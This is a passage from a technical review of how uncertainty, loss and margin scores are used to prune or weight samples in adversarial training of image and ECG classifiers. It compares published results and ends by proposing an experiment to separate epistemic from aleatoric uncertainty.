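Another common score, EL2N, resembles the loss. It is the length of the error vector $p - y$, averaged over a few networks, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For cross-entropy loss, $p - y$ is the gradient with respect to the network's raw scores, so EL2N measures how strongly a sample pushes the network to change its output during training.

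Inputs A, B and C from the earlier table show how much these measures differ. Neither model favors a class for A, the two confidently predict different classes for B, and both confidently predict the second class for C. Suppose the true label is the first class for all three. For the variation score, the two models represent the same network at two points in training.

| Measure | A | B | C | Most important |
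|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the averaged prediction | 0.693 | 0.693 | 4.605 | C |
| EL2N | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.400 | C |
| Gap between the two averaged probabilities (small = near the boundary) | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | A and B |
| Standard deviation of the label's probability | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | B |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.056 | A and B |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.637 | 0 | B |

Both uncertainty scores put C at the bottom (tied with A, in the case of mutual information), while the loss puts it far ahead.

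The loss and EL2N depend on the label, unlike the uncertainty scores. If C's label were the second class, its loss would be 0.010, making it the easiest of the three samples, but its entropy and mutual information would stay the same.

### The argument for epistemic uncertainty

*Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (2019) conjectures that a sample's epistemic uncertainty is a better guide to its usefulness than its aleatoric uncertainty. The reasoning is that a sample with high mutual information should teach the model the most, because its label is expected to reveal the most about the weights. A sample with high aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguous or has an unreliable label, so training on it teaches the model noise. On this argument, a trainer should choose B and avoid A, which is possible when selecting samples by mutual information but not by entropy.

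The conjecture concerns active learning, where the labels are not yet known. *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (2025) distinguishes active learning, which selects samples to label, from data pruning, which selects samples to keep. In adversarial training, the trainer already has all the labels, so a score computed without them leaves out available evidence.

Mutual information does not measure whether a label counts against all the sampled models. Input C, for example, has zero mutual information because its label favours neither model. But the label is strong evidence that both models are wrong, and training on C changes the weights more than training on A or B.

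The loss ranks C first, but that ranking may be wrong. If the label is correct, both models can learn something from C. If the image is mislabelled, training on C teaches them a mistake, and the high loss makes the mistake more influential. The predictions and the label are the same in both cases, so we can't tell them apart using any of the scores in the table.

A label can also count as informative about the weights without improving robust accuracy. This happens when the label distinguishes between plausible models that differ in their predictions on clean images but not in their resistance to attack.

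### Results from active learning

Active learning is the fairest test of the argument on clean accuracy. Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles of five small networks, repeatedly adding the most uncertain samples to the training set. On MNIST, they started with 20 images and added five per round. Mutual information was the best of the epistemic measures they tried, but predictive entropy did equally well, and expected entropy, the aleatoric measure, also did very well. Choosing at random beat every uncertainty score until the training set reached about 100 images.

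On Fashion-MNIST, the experiment started with 1,000 images and added 15 per round. All the epistemic measures, including mutual information, did worse than predictive entropy and expected entropy. Beyond about 1,500 images, they also did slightly worse than random choice, but the runs varied more than on MNIST, so this small gap is weak evidence. Expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, and its success counts against the argument, which implies that choosing by aleatoric uncertainty should pick the least useful samples.

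Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Active Learning*, ran the more relevant test by training networks on attacked versions of the chosen samples. They compared ten selection rules with random choice across six combinations of architecture and image dataset, using four datasets and training 15,105 networks. The rules included mutual information and predictive entropy from ten dropout passes, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the DeepFool distance.

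Mutual information was among the best rules for clean accuracy and beat random selection, but random selection beat all ten rules for robust accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared random selection with each rule on every dataset and architecture under three attacks, and all 180 comparisons were statistically significant.

They blame the rules' preference for extreme samples. On SVHN, they measured how much the distribution of entropies in each rule's chosen samples differed from that of the whole pool. The larger the difference, the lower the robust accuracy tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.65 over 18 rounds. They then designed a rule that chooses samples with the same distribution of entropies as the pool, and it beat random choice by up to 3.84%.

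The epistemic argument does get some support from the ranking of the losing rules. Entropy, with or without dropout, was among the five rules with the lowest robust accuracy, but mutual information was not. Avoiding ambiguous samples may therefore have helped, though not enough to outweigh the other disadvantages of selecting by uncertainty. Guo and colleagues did not measure the bias towards high mutual information itself, so their explanation is less well supported for that rule than for entropy.

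### Label noise and robust overfitting

The claim that networks learn noise from ambiguous samples has better support for adversarial training than for ordinary training. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when networks fit deliberately mislabelled training data, their error under attack rises sharply with the share of wrong labels, while error on clean test data rises much more slowly.

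Correctly labelled datasets can have a similar problem because the attack changes the image while training keeps the original label. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) gives the example of many identical images whose class is certain. Suppose an attack makes them slightly ambiguous, so that the original class is right only 90% of the time. Training still labels them all with that class, which is equivalent to 10% of the labels being wrong.

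Leaving out a term for sampling error, their lower bound on this noise for a budget $\varepsilon$ is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here $q$ is the average true probability of the assigned labels on clean images, and $L$, $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ describe how steeply the true probabilities slope and curve around an image. For small budgets, the first term dominates. It grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the data, and lowering $q$ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes it ten times as large. Aleatoric uncertainty in the clean images therefore does extra harm when those images are attacked.

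In a supporting experiment, they attacked a set of CIFAR-10 images once, with a budget of 16/255, and then trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The network overfitted noticeably. Training on images with Gaussian noise as large as 80/255 did not cause overfitting, so the size of the perturbation alone can't explain it.

This is one explanation for robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in adversarial training. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) report that a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.74% at its best point to 41.84% at the end of training, while its clean accuracy rose slightly. They argue that the network first learns the easy samples and later memorises the labels of hard ones, for which full confidence in a single class is inappropriate.

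Dong, Xu and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts and found that largely the same samples were hard for both, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between the networks' losses on attacked training samples. The difficulty seems to come from the data and the attack rather than from gaps in what one network learned. It could still be epistemic, since mutual information doesn't detect gaps that all the networks share.

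Softening the targets of suspect samples worked better than discarding the samples. A method in which two networks filter samples for each other ended training with a robust accuracy of 48.49%. Dong, Xu and colleagues kept every sample and penalised predictions that strayed from the network's own running average, and their method ended at 49.62%. They attribute the difference to the training data lost to filtering.

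### Removing easy or difficult samples

In ordinary training, removing the easy samples often works well. Maroto and Frossard cite a study that discarded the samples with the lowest EL2N scores, up to half of CIFAR-10, without losing accuracy. Several studies of adversarial training recommend removing the hard samples instead.

Dong, Liu and Shang removed the samples with the lowest learning stability first. They could discard up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet while losing less than one percentage point of robust accuracy. Removing about 30% of CIFAR-10 was enough to eliminate robust overfitting under PGD training. Many of the discarded images looked ambiguous, but after inspecting them the researchers concluded that they were not simply mislabelled.

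Lee and colleagues tested what networks learn from such samples. An adversarially trained network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images if they were in its training set and 0% if they were not. The 0% is partly due to how they chose the images, which are the ones networks most often get wrong. In a more informative test, they gave the same 5,000 images random labels, and robust accuracy on test images stayed about the same. When they gave the 5,000 easiest images random labels instead, robust accuracy fell steadily during training. The correct labels of the hardest images had evidently contributed very little to robustness.

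Hard samples can still be useful, however. When Liu and colleagues added training samples from easiest to hardest, the extra data kept helping as long as they stopped training before robust overfitting set in. Lee and colleagues also found that robust accuracy began to decline again once they removed more than the hardest 20% of samples. They propose keeping all the samples and softening each label in proportion to the sample's difficulty.

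Maroto and Frossard argue that the right choice of samples also depends on the amount of data. They use a toy problem in which a linear rule labels random inputs and a second linear model learns the rule. With plenty of data and ordinary training, removing the samples far from the boundary makes the error fall exponentially with the size of the dataset, much faster than without pruning. Adversarial training with a large enough budget removes this advantage. An attack can push a sample across the true boundary if its margin is smaller than the budget, which makes its label wrong, and removing the samples far from the boundary increases the share of these mislabeled samples. When they also removed every sample with a margin below the budget, the exponential improvement returned.

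Real images have no known true boundary, so their method, PUMA, uses the margin $m_i$ that DeepFool finds for an already robust network. A positive margin means that the network classifies the sample correctly. PUMA removes the samples with the largest margins and gives each remaining sample its own attack budget:

$$\varepsilon_i = \max\big(-\varepsilon,\ \min(m_i,\ \varepsilon)\big)$$

A sample near the boundary gets a weak attack. If the network misclassifies a sample, $\varepsilon_i$ is negative and the perturbation lowers the loss instead of raising it.

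The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with a million added synthetic images. They measured robust accuracy with Carlini-Wagner attacks. "Difficult" and "easy" refer to how often a network misclassified a sample during training.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 87.87 | 58.57 |
| Random 22% removed | 87.64 | 58.27 |
| Most difficult 12% removed | 86.05 | 58.40 |
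| Easiest 22% removed | 88.87 | 57.40 |
| PUMA budgets, nothing removed | 89.91 | 58.18 |
| PUMA budgets, 20% removed | 90.65 | 58.42 |

With this much data, removing the most difficult samples no longer improved robust accuracy but still reduced clean accuracy. The studies that favour removing them used datasets of ordinary size, so the results are compatible. Most of PUMA's gain came from the individual budgets, which added 2.0 percentage points of clean accuracy, compared with 0.7 from pruning.

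PUMA did less well on a harder dataset of larger photographs in 100 classes. Its budgets alone raised clean accuracy from 38.28% to 43.69% but lowered robust accuracy from 14.56% to 13.05%. Also removing 10% of the samples cut robust accuracy to 7.22%. More than 80% of the dataset's images had margins below 8/255, so PUMA weakened or reversed the attack on most of the training set.

A margin from a single network doesn't show whether another network would disagree. Either model would give input A a margin near zero, so PUMA would hardly attack it. PUMA would probably attack input B at full strength if it used model 1, which confidently predicts the correct class, but would probably reverse the attack if it used model 2, which confidently predicts the wrong one. Mutual information would identify B as a sample whose margin is unreliable. The pruning experiments ranked samples by loss, stability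 or margin, so they don't show whether samples like B are among the hard ones worth keeping.

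## Choosing and weighting adversarial training samples by uncertainty

Ranking samples by uncertainty can save computation in adversarial training if the trainer drops the low-ranked samples, or keeps them but attacks only the high-ranked ones. A trainer can also weight each sample's loss by its uncertainty score. This saves no computation, but it might make the network more robust. Choosing the same number of samples at random saves just as much computation, needs no scores, and beat all ten selection rules that Guo and colleagues tried. Selecting by uncertainty therefore has to beat random selection by enough to justify computing the scores.

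### Dynamic-uncertainty pruning

Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, rank samples by how much the network's confidence in the correct class fluctuates during training. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the correct class after epoch $k$, and $\mu_k$ its average over the last $J$ epochs (ten in these experiments). The score is the average over training of

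$$P_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}\big(p_{k-j}-\mu_k\big)^2}$$

and the trainer drops the samples with the lowest scores. The short window makes the score respond to fast changes and mostly ignore slow ones. A probability that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 300 epochs scores about 0.01, while one that alternates between 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.21. Samples that the network always gets right score low, but so do samples that it always gets wrong, so pruning can remove both.

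Nieth and colleagues compared three versions of the score. One comes from ordinary training, and the other two come from adversarial training, based on the network's predictions for either the clean images or their attacked versions. They scored the CIFAR-10 samples, removed some of them, adversarially trained a new network on the rest, and tested it with AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for an $L_2$ budget of 128/255 and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

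| Removed | Source of the score | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 72.97 | 54.19 |
| 25% | Ordinary training | 71.50 | 50.22 |
| 25% | Adversarial training, clean images | 72.41 | 50.10 |
| 25% | Adversarial training, attacked images | 72.81 | 52.58 |
| 25% | Random choice | 67.20 | 47.58 |
| 50% | Ordinary training | 62.93 | 39.47 |
| 50% | Adversarial training, clean images | 63.07 | 33.86 |
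| 50% | Adversarial training, attacked images | 66.93 | 41.04 |
| 50% | Random choice | 64.21 | 44.93 |

Scores from attacked images did best of the three throughout. With a quarter of the data removed, they beat random choice by 5.0 to 5.6 percentage points. With half removed, they still beat random choice under $L_2$ but did 3.9 points worse than it under $L_\infty$, the norm that most robustness benchmarks use.

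Training on the 75% of samples with the highest dynamic uncertainty, computed on attacked images, was 1.73 times as fast as training on all samples under $L_2$ and 1.55 times as fast under $L_\infty$. Using a quarter less data should by itself make training only 1.33 times as fast. The rest of the speed-up may come from the choice of checkpoint, since Nieth and colleagues kept the epoch that did best on validation images. If their figures count only the time up to that epoch, the runs trained for different numbers of epochs. Under $L_\infty$, the run on randomly chosen samples, which was 2.83 times as fast, would have stopped after about 47% as many epochs as the full-data run, compared with 86% for the run pruned by dynamic uncertainty.

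These speed-ups also exclude the time spent on scoring, which requires a complete adversarial training run on the full dataset. Including that run, training a single pruned model takes 58% longer than ordinary adversarial training under $L_2$ and 65% longer under $L_\infty$. Pruning saves time overall only if at least three models are trained on the same pruned data.

Scores from ordinary training would take much less compute, but they pick different samples. When Nieth and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-10, the scores from ordinary training and those from attacked images agreed on whether to keep or remove only about two thirds of the images. Two unrelated rankings would agree on half. If both scores followed bell curves, agreement on two thirds would correspond to a correlation of 0.5.

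Dynamic uncertainty is the closest to an epistemic score of the measures in this section that researchers have used to prune adversarial training data. The square of $P_k$ is the variance of the correct class's probability over ten checkpoints, which is essentially the softmax variance for one class with checkpoints in place of dropout passes.

However, successive checkpoints of one network are much more alike than independently trained networks, so they can share gaps in knowledge. Their predictions can also fluctuate for reasons other than missing knowledge, such as a high learning rate. Attacked images also change between epochs, because each epoch needs a new attack. An ambiguous image near the decision boundary could then score high because the attack succeeds in some epochs and fails in others. Nieth and colleagues did not test which kind of uncertainty their score measures.

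### Extrapolation to two million images

Robust networks increasingly train on millions of synthetic images, and scoring all of them would defeat the purpose of pruning. Nieth and colleagues therefore computed scores only for 100,000 synthetic images and the original CIFAR-10 images. They estimated each remaining image's score by averaging the scores of its nearest neighbours, which they found by comparing image features from a pretrained network.

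They then used the estimates to choose one million of two million synthetic images. Under $L_\infty$, the resulting network had a robust accuracy of 62.29%, compared with 63.13% for a random million. When they ranked images only within each class, so that every class kept the same share, robust accuracy rose to 63.56%. Under $L_2$, the class-balanced selection reached 81.28% and random selection reached 80.79%.

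These gains of 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points are too small to be convincing. Nieth and colleagues also list an earlier network that other researchers trained with the same set-up on a million synthetic images, without this kind of selection. Its robust accuracy under $L_2$ was 79.98%, 0.81 points below their own random run. The gap between these two runs is larger than the gain from selection. All these networks trained for the same number of steps, so the selection did not shorten training either.

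A smaller test shows how much the extrapolation loses. On 50,000 synthetic images under $L_\infty$, Nieth and colleagues compared extrapolated scores with scores from a full training run:

| Removed | Full scores | Extrapolated scores | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.26 | 50.39 | 47.95 |
| 50% | 48.52 | 42.11 | 45.37 |

With half the images removed, selection was 3.2 points better than random choice without extrapolation and 3.3 points worse with it. Averaging over neighbours pulls the scores towards the mean, so an unusual image's score no longer stands out.

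*Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* extends the method by replacing the average over neighbours with a small neural network that passes information between similar images. In its tests of ordinary training, pruning with full scores took longer than training once on all the data, while pruning with extrapolated scores saved time from the first run. Dynamic uncertainty again did worse than random choice once pruning removed more than half the data. On a million synthetic images in 100 classes, pruning with full scores gave higher accuracy than training on all the images, which the paper attributes to the removal of noisy images. This is consistent with dynamic uncertainty pruning samples the network never learns.

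### Selecting by the entropy of one network

Several methods rank samples by the entropy of a single network's prediction. Researchers usually treat this as total uncertainty, but one network can't provide a measure of disagreement between models, so total and aleatoric uncertainty are identical. In the earlier table, both models give input A a 50/50 prediction, confidently disagree about B and confidently agree on C. Model 1 alone has an entropy of 0.693 nats on A and 0.056 on both B and C. A selection rule that uses this entropy will choose A, the input to avoid under the epistemic argument, and will rank B and C equally.

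*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Yang, Peracchio and colleagues, 2025) uses such a rule to train a network on children's electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The network predicts whether the heart's main chamber pumps out too little blood with each beat. Each training round computes the entropy for all training samples and attacks only the 30% with the highest entropy. The attack alters each recording's latent code in an autoencoder rather than the signal itself, so that the result still looks like a plausible ECG.

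The method mainly helped when data were scarce. With 10% of the 124,265 training recordings and no adversarial training, the AUROC for the main outcome was 0.88, compared with 0.94 on the full data. Adversarial training on the uncertain samples raised it to within 0.03 of the full-data result. To test the selection rule, Yang and colleagues also attacked every sample and compared the results for patients with pacemakers. The outcomes below are thresholds for the share of blood that the chamber pumps out, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

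| Outcome | Attack the 30% most uncertain | Attack all samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 0.68 (0.66–0.71) | 0.65 (0.64–0.68) |
| 40% or less | 0.73 (0.69–0.74) | 0.69 (0.67–0.69) |
| 30% or less | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) | 0.65 (0.61–0.67) |

Attacking fewer samples gave better results on all three outcomes, although the intervals overlap or touch. It should also reduce attack computation by nearly 70%, because scoring a sample takes one prediction, while attacking it takes 20 gradient steps.

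The comparison does not include training on a random 30% of the recordings, so the benefit may not come from uncertainty. Class balance could also explain it. Only 2.7% of the training recordings are positive for the main outcome, and a network that learns from such data will be confident about most of the negatives. If every positive recording were among the most uncertain 30%, positives would make up 9% of the selected data. A random selection with the same class balance might have done as well. All these results are also for unattacked recordings, so they show better learning from little data but not robustness to attack.

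Entropy-weighted adversarial training (EWAT), which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps all the samples and changes their weights. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) gives the rule: EWAT multiplies the loss on attacked sample $n$ by

$$1 + \frac{H_n}{\bar H}$$

where $H_n$ is the entropy of the network's prediction for the attacked image and $\bar H$ is the average entropy in the batch. If A, B and C were the attacked images in a batch of three, model 1 would give A a weight of 3.58 and the other two 1.21 each. Every sample still needs an attack, so EWAT saves no computation.

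A newer method applies entropy weights to distillation, in which a small student network learns from the predictions of a larger robust teacher. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) attacks the student, shows the attacked image to the teacher, and gives the sample less weight if the teacher's prediction has low entropy, because attacks on the student often fail to transfer when the teacher is very confident. On CIFAR-10, the teacher's entropy separated transferable from non-transferable samples with an AUROC of 0.772. Computing the weights from attacked images gave higher robust accuracy than computing them from clean images, which agrees with what Nieth and colleagues found for pruning.

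This method can favour the opposite samples from those the epistemic argument recommends. Suppose an attack makes the student confidently wrong while the teacher stays confidently right. The two networks then disagree as models 1 and 2 do on input B, so the mutual information is high if we treat them as a small ensemble. The method gives such samples less weight, and the results suggest that this helps. But the teacher is a larger network that has already finished training, so the pair poorly represents the set of equally plausible models.

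### Attackability

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, argue that uncertainty is a poor measure of how small a perturbation can change the prediction, which is what the trainer needs to know. They trained a detector to predict this directly. They used FGSM to find the smallest successful perturbation for each image on three networks of different designs, and called an image attackable if that perturbation was below 0.05 and robust if it was above 0.39. For each network, they then trained a small classifier to predict these labels from the network's internal features, and they averaged the three classifiers' outputs. They tested the detector on new images and a fourth network that it had never seen.

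Their uncertainty baseline was low confidence, meaning a low probability for the predicted class. They measured it either on the fourth network or as an average over the other three. The table gives the F1 score for images that are attackable or robust on all four networks. F1 combines the share of flagged images that were flagged correctly with the share of target images found.

| Images to find | Fourth network's confidence | Average confidence of the three | Trained detector |
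|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable, CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| Attackable, CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| Robust, CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

Low confidence was nearly as good as the detector for finding attackable images, but high confidence was almost useless for finding robust ones. A network can evidently be very confident about an image even when a small perturbation would change its prediction, so a training rule that skips confident images will skip many that are easy to attack.

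Raina and Gales then ranked images for adversarial training in three ways: at random, by the entropy of the network they were training, and by the detector. They took a network that had finished ordinary training and trained it further on attacked versions of the chosen images. The detector's ranking gave the most robust network at every fraction of the data. Attacking 40% of the images gave robustness competitive with attacking all of them.

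This is better evidence than the ECG study because it includes a comparison with random choice, but it still has weaknesses. The detector had already learned how attackable these images were on three networks, because they came from the 10,000 that Raina and Gales had held out to train it. The test also used only PGD, with a budget of 0.03. The detector needs three trained networks and attacks on all of them, so the saving is real only if those networks already exist or the trainer can reuse the detector.

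Entropy, which failed here, measures total uncertainty, and neither baseline measures disagreement between the three networks. Another result suggests that disagreement might not have helped much. Raina and Gales also tried to detect images that were attackable on the fourth network but on none of the other three. Flagging every image gives an F1 score of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of such images, so the best F1 score cannot be lower than that. The detector's best score on CIFAR-10 was 0.006, so at most 0.3% of the images were attackable on the fourth network alone. Low resistance to attack therefore seems to be mostly shared between networks, and a score that measures differences between them would miss it.

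### Selecting by loss or margin

The main rivals to uncertainty scores use the label. Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, provide the most careful comparison with random choice, with 30 networks per setting and AutoAttack for the test. They trained with a one-step attack and pruned once, at an early epoch. Their loss-based rule removes samples from both ends of the ranking, half with the lowest loss and half with the highest. The results for CIFAR-10 are:

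| Removed | Rule | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 44.59 | 30.2 |
| 20% | Random | 39.63 | 25.6 |
| 20% | Loss | 37.84 | 26.4 |
| 60% | Random | 33.54 | 16.0 |
| 60% | Loss | 25.32 | 16.6 |

Random removal was clearly best at both rates. Removing only low-loss samples reduced robust accuracy the most, while removing only high-loss samples reduced it slightly more than random removal did. On MNIST, robust accuracy was almost unchanged after the loss rule removed 60% of the data, at 70.11% compared with 70.05% for the full dataset. Kaufmann and colleagues call this an improvement, but the 0.06-point difference is far smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was over 7 points.

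Randomly removing a fifth of CIFAR-10 lost 5.0 points here, similar to the 5.8 to 6.6 points lost when Nieth and colleagues randomly removed a quarter. This similarity makes it less likely that shorter training explains their poor random result, which gives some support to dynamic uncertainty's advantage at 25%.

In *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues instead select samples by loss. Each batch contains clean images and their attacked versions, and only the half with the highest loss is used to update the weights. On CIFAR-10, this did better than random selection, mostly on clean accuracy, and came close to the robust accuracy of training on the whole batch. But training time fell by only 2%, from 20,200 to 19,771 seconds, because the method has to attack every image before it can rank the results. The 20 attack steps per image take far more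 computation than the final update it skips for the discarded samples. The robustness tests used only PGD.

To avoid that cost, Fan, Liu and Chen (2022), in *Case-Aware Adversarial Training*, reuse old attacks. Their score for an attacked image is

$$w = \max_{k\neq y}\,\log p_k - \log p_y$$

which is positive when some wrong class $k$ is more probable than the correct class $y$. They keep a running average of each sample's past scores and draw samples with high averages more often, so that only the samples they draw need a new attack. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 60% robust accuracy in 2.37 hours, compared with 7.50 hours for ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, the time to reach 90% fell only from 1,075 to 942 seconds.

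Fan and colleagues describe their score as a measure of uncertainty, but it is highest for confident mistakes. A 50/50 prediction gives $w = 0$, while a prediction of 0.99 for the wrong class gives 4.6. Their method enforces a class balance in every batch, but they did not compare its threefold speed-up with random sampling that has the same balance. They tested only with PGD and do not state the perturbation budget, so the 60% is hard to compare with other results.

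Two better-known methods reweight samples instead of selecting them. MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) gives extra weight to images whose correct class has a low probability even before the attack. GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) gives extra weight to images that PGD can flip in few steps. A network trained with such weights can do well against PGD and still be vulnerable to other attacks, because training does little to widen the margins of samples with low weight. According to *One-vs-the-Rest Loss*, EWAT's developers started from the observation that methods of this kind tend to produce high-entropy predictions, which they blamed for the vulnerability.

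*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* considers the logit margin a better explanation than entropy. The logit margin is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. The paper proves that weighting the usual classification loss, as GAIRAT and EWAT do, is less effective at increasing this margin than the paper's proposed loss. GAIRAT's gains under PGD are therefore weak evidence of real robustness. The proof does not show how much of MART's gain remains under stronger attacks, because MART applies its weights to a different term of the loss.

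### The lack of a purely epistemic method

As of October 2026, no published method seems to prune or weight adversarial training data by mutual information or another purely epistemic score. The closest test is an active-learning experiment by Guo and colleagues, in which selecting samples by mutual information gave lower robust accuracy than selecting them at random. Evidential Adversarial Training, from Sournac and colleagues, estimates epistemic uncertainty but trains on every sample. PUMA sets its attack budgets by a margin.

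Researchers have used epistemic uncertainty in attacks and defences without using it to choose training data. Tuna and colleagues built attacks that maximise the variance over dropout passes instead of the loss, and found them about as strong as the usual ones. Combining the two objectives gave stronger attacks than either alone. An adversarial trainer could use such attacks to choose the perturbation for each sample, but it would still have to attack just as many samples.

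In *Uncertainty as a Swiss army knife*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022) add a defence that uses uncertainty to reverse an attack on an input. They report a success rate of around 95% in the worst case, with no loss of clean accuracy. The defence is for attacks such as DeepFool, which leave the image close to the decision boundary, so we can infer little from the result about full-length PGD. The result also isn't evidence about which samples to train on.

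The gap may exist partly because computing mutual information from a deep ensemble takes about five adversarial training runs, which is more computation than pruning one run could save. Training five ordinary networks instead would take about 5/11, or 45%, of the computation of one adversarial run of the same length with a ten-step attack. Pruning would then have to remove nearly half the data just to offset the added computation, and at that rate, scores from ordinary training did worse than random selection in the experiments by Nieth and colleagues.

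### An experiment that would test the split

Before considering compute, an ablation could show whether distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helps at all. It would compare training on samples chosen by mutual information, by expected entropy, by predictive entropy and at random, with the same number of attacks and weight updates each time. The three uncertainty scores should come from one ensemble of separately trained networks, so that they differ only in their formulas.

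The ensemble should not have trained on the images it scores. Networks that have memorised an image will agree on its label, which pushes mutual information towards zero however much they disagreed before training on it. The researcher could train one ensemble on each half of the data and use it to score the other half. The attacked images should come from an attack on a separate network, because an attack on the ensemble's averaged prediction can suppress the disagreement being measured.

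The samples ranked highest by epistemic uncertainty may overlap too much with those ranked highest by aleatoric uncertainty for a comparison to show a difference. Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.93 between the two scores for most methods on CIFAR-10. If both scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.93 means that the top half of the data by one score shares about 89% of its images with the top half by the other. Any difference in robust accuracy would then have to come from the remaining 11%.

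A second comparison could avoid this problem by grouping images with nearly the same predictive entropy and splitting each group at its median mutual information. One network would train on the upper halves, where more of the uncertainty comes from disagreement, and another on the lower halves, where more of it comes from ambiguity. The two training sets would share no images but have almost the same distribution of total uncertainty. This would also remove the preference for extreme entropies that Guo and colleagues blame for the failure of their selection rules.

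Ranking by mutual information also counts shared information more than once when the trainer picks many samples together. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that the method was designed to pick one point and retrain immediately, but that users commonly take the top-scoring batch, which amounts to adding the separate scores. Two copies of input B would have a combined score of 1.274 nats, although the total uncertainty about which of the two models is right is only 0.693 nats. A fair test of epistemic ranking should therefore include a version that avoids near-duplicates. It should also give every selection the same class balance, since balancing alone moved the result from worse than random selection to slightly better in the two-million-image experiment.

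In the tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, robust accuracy after randomly removing 20% of CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.62 points between runs. With that much variation, detecting a one-point difference between two selection rules with 80% probability takes about six runs per rule, and detecting a half-point difference takes about 24. The test should use AutoAttack and report results for both the best and the final epoch, because a rule that removes noisy samples may mainly prevent robust overfitting.

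If the epistemic argument is right, mutual information should beat random choice, expected entropy should do worst, and predictive entropy should fall in between. If mutual information and expected entropy do equally well in the matched comparison, separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty doesn't help choose samples, even if both measures beat random choice. If random choice wins again, the problem is probably with ranking samples by uncertainty in general.

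Repeating the experiment with some images deliberately mislabelled would test the claim that epistemic ranking avoids noise. *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure* (2023) notes that very noisy samples can have low epistemic uncertainty because the models keep getting them wrong in the same way. Ranking by mutual information should then place many of the mislabelled images low, while a loss-based rule that keeps the hardest samples would choose them first. The advantage of mutual information over the loss-based rule should grow with the share of wrong labels. But ranking by mutual information would also exclude correctly labelled images that all the networks misclassify, just as it would exclude input C.
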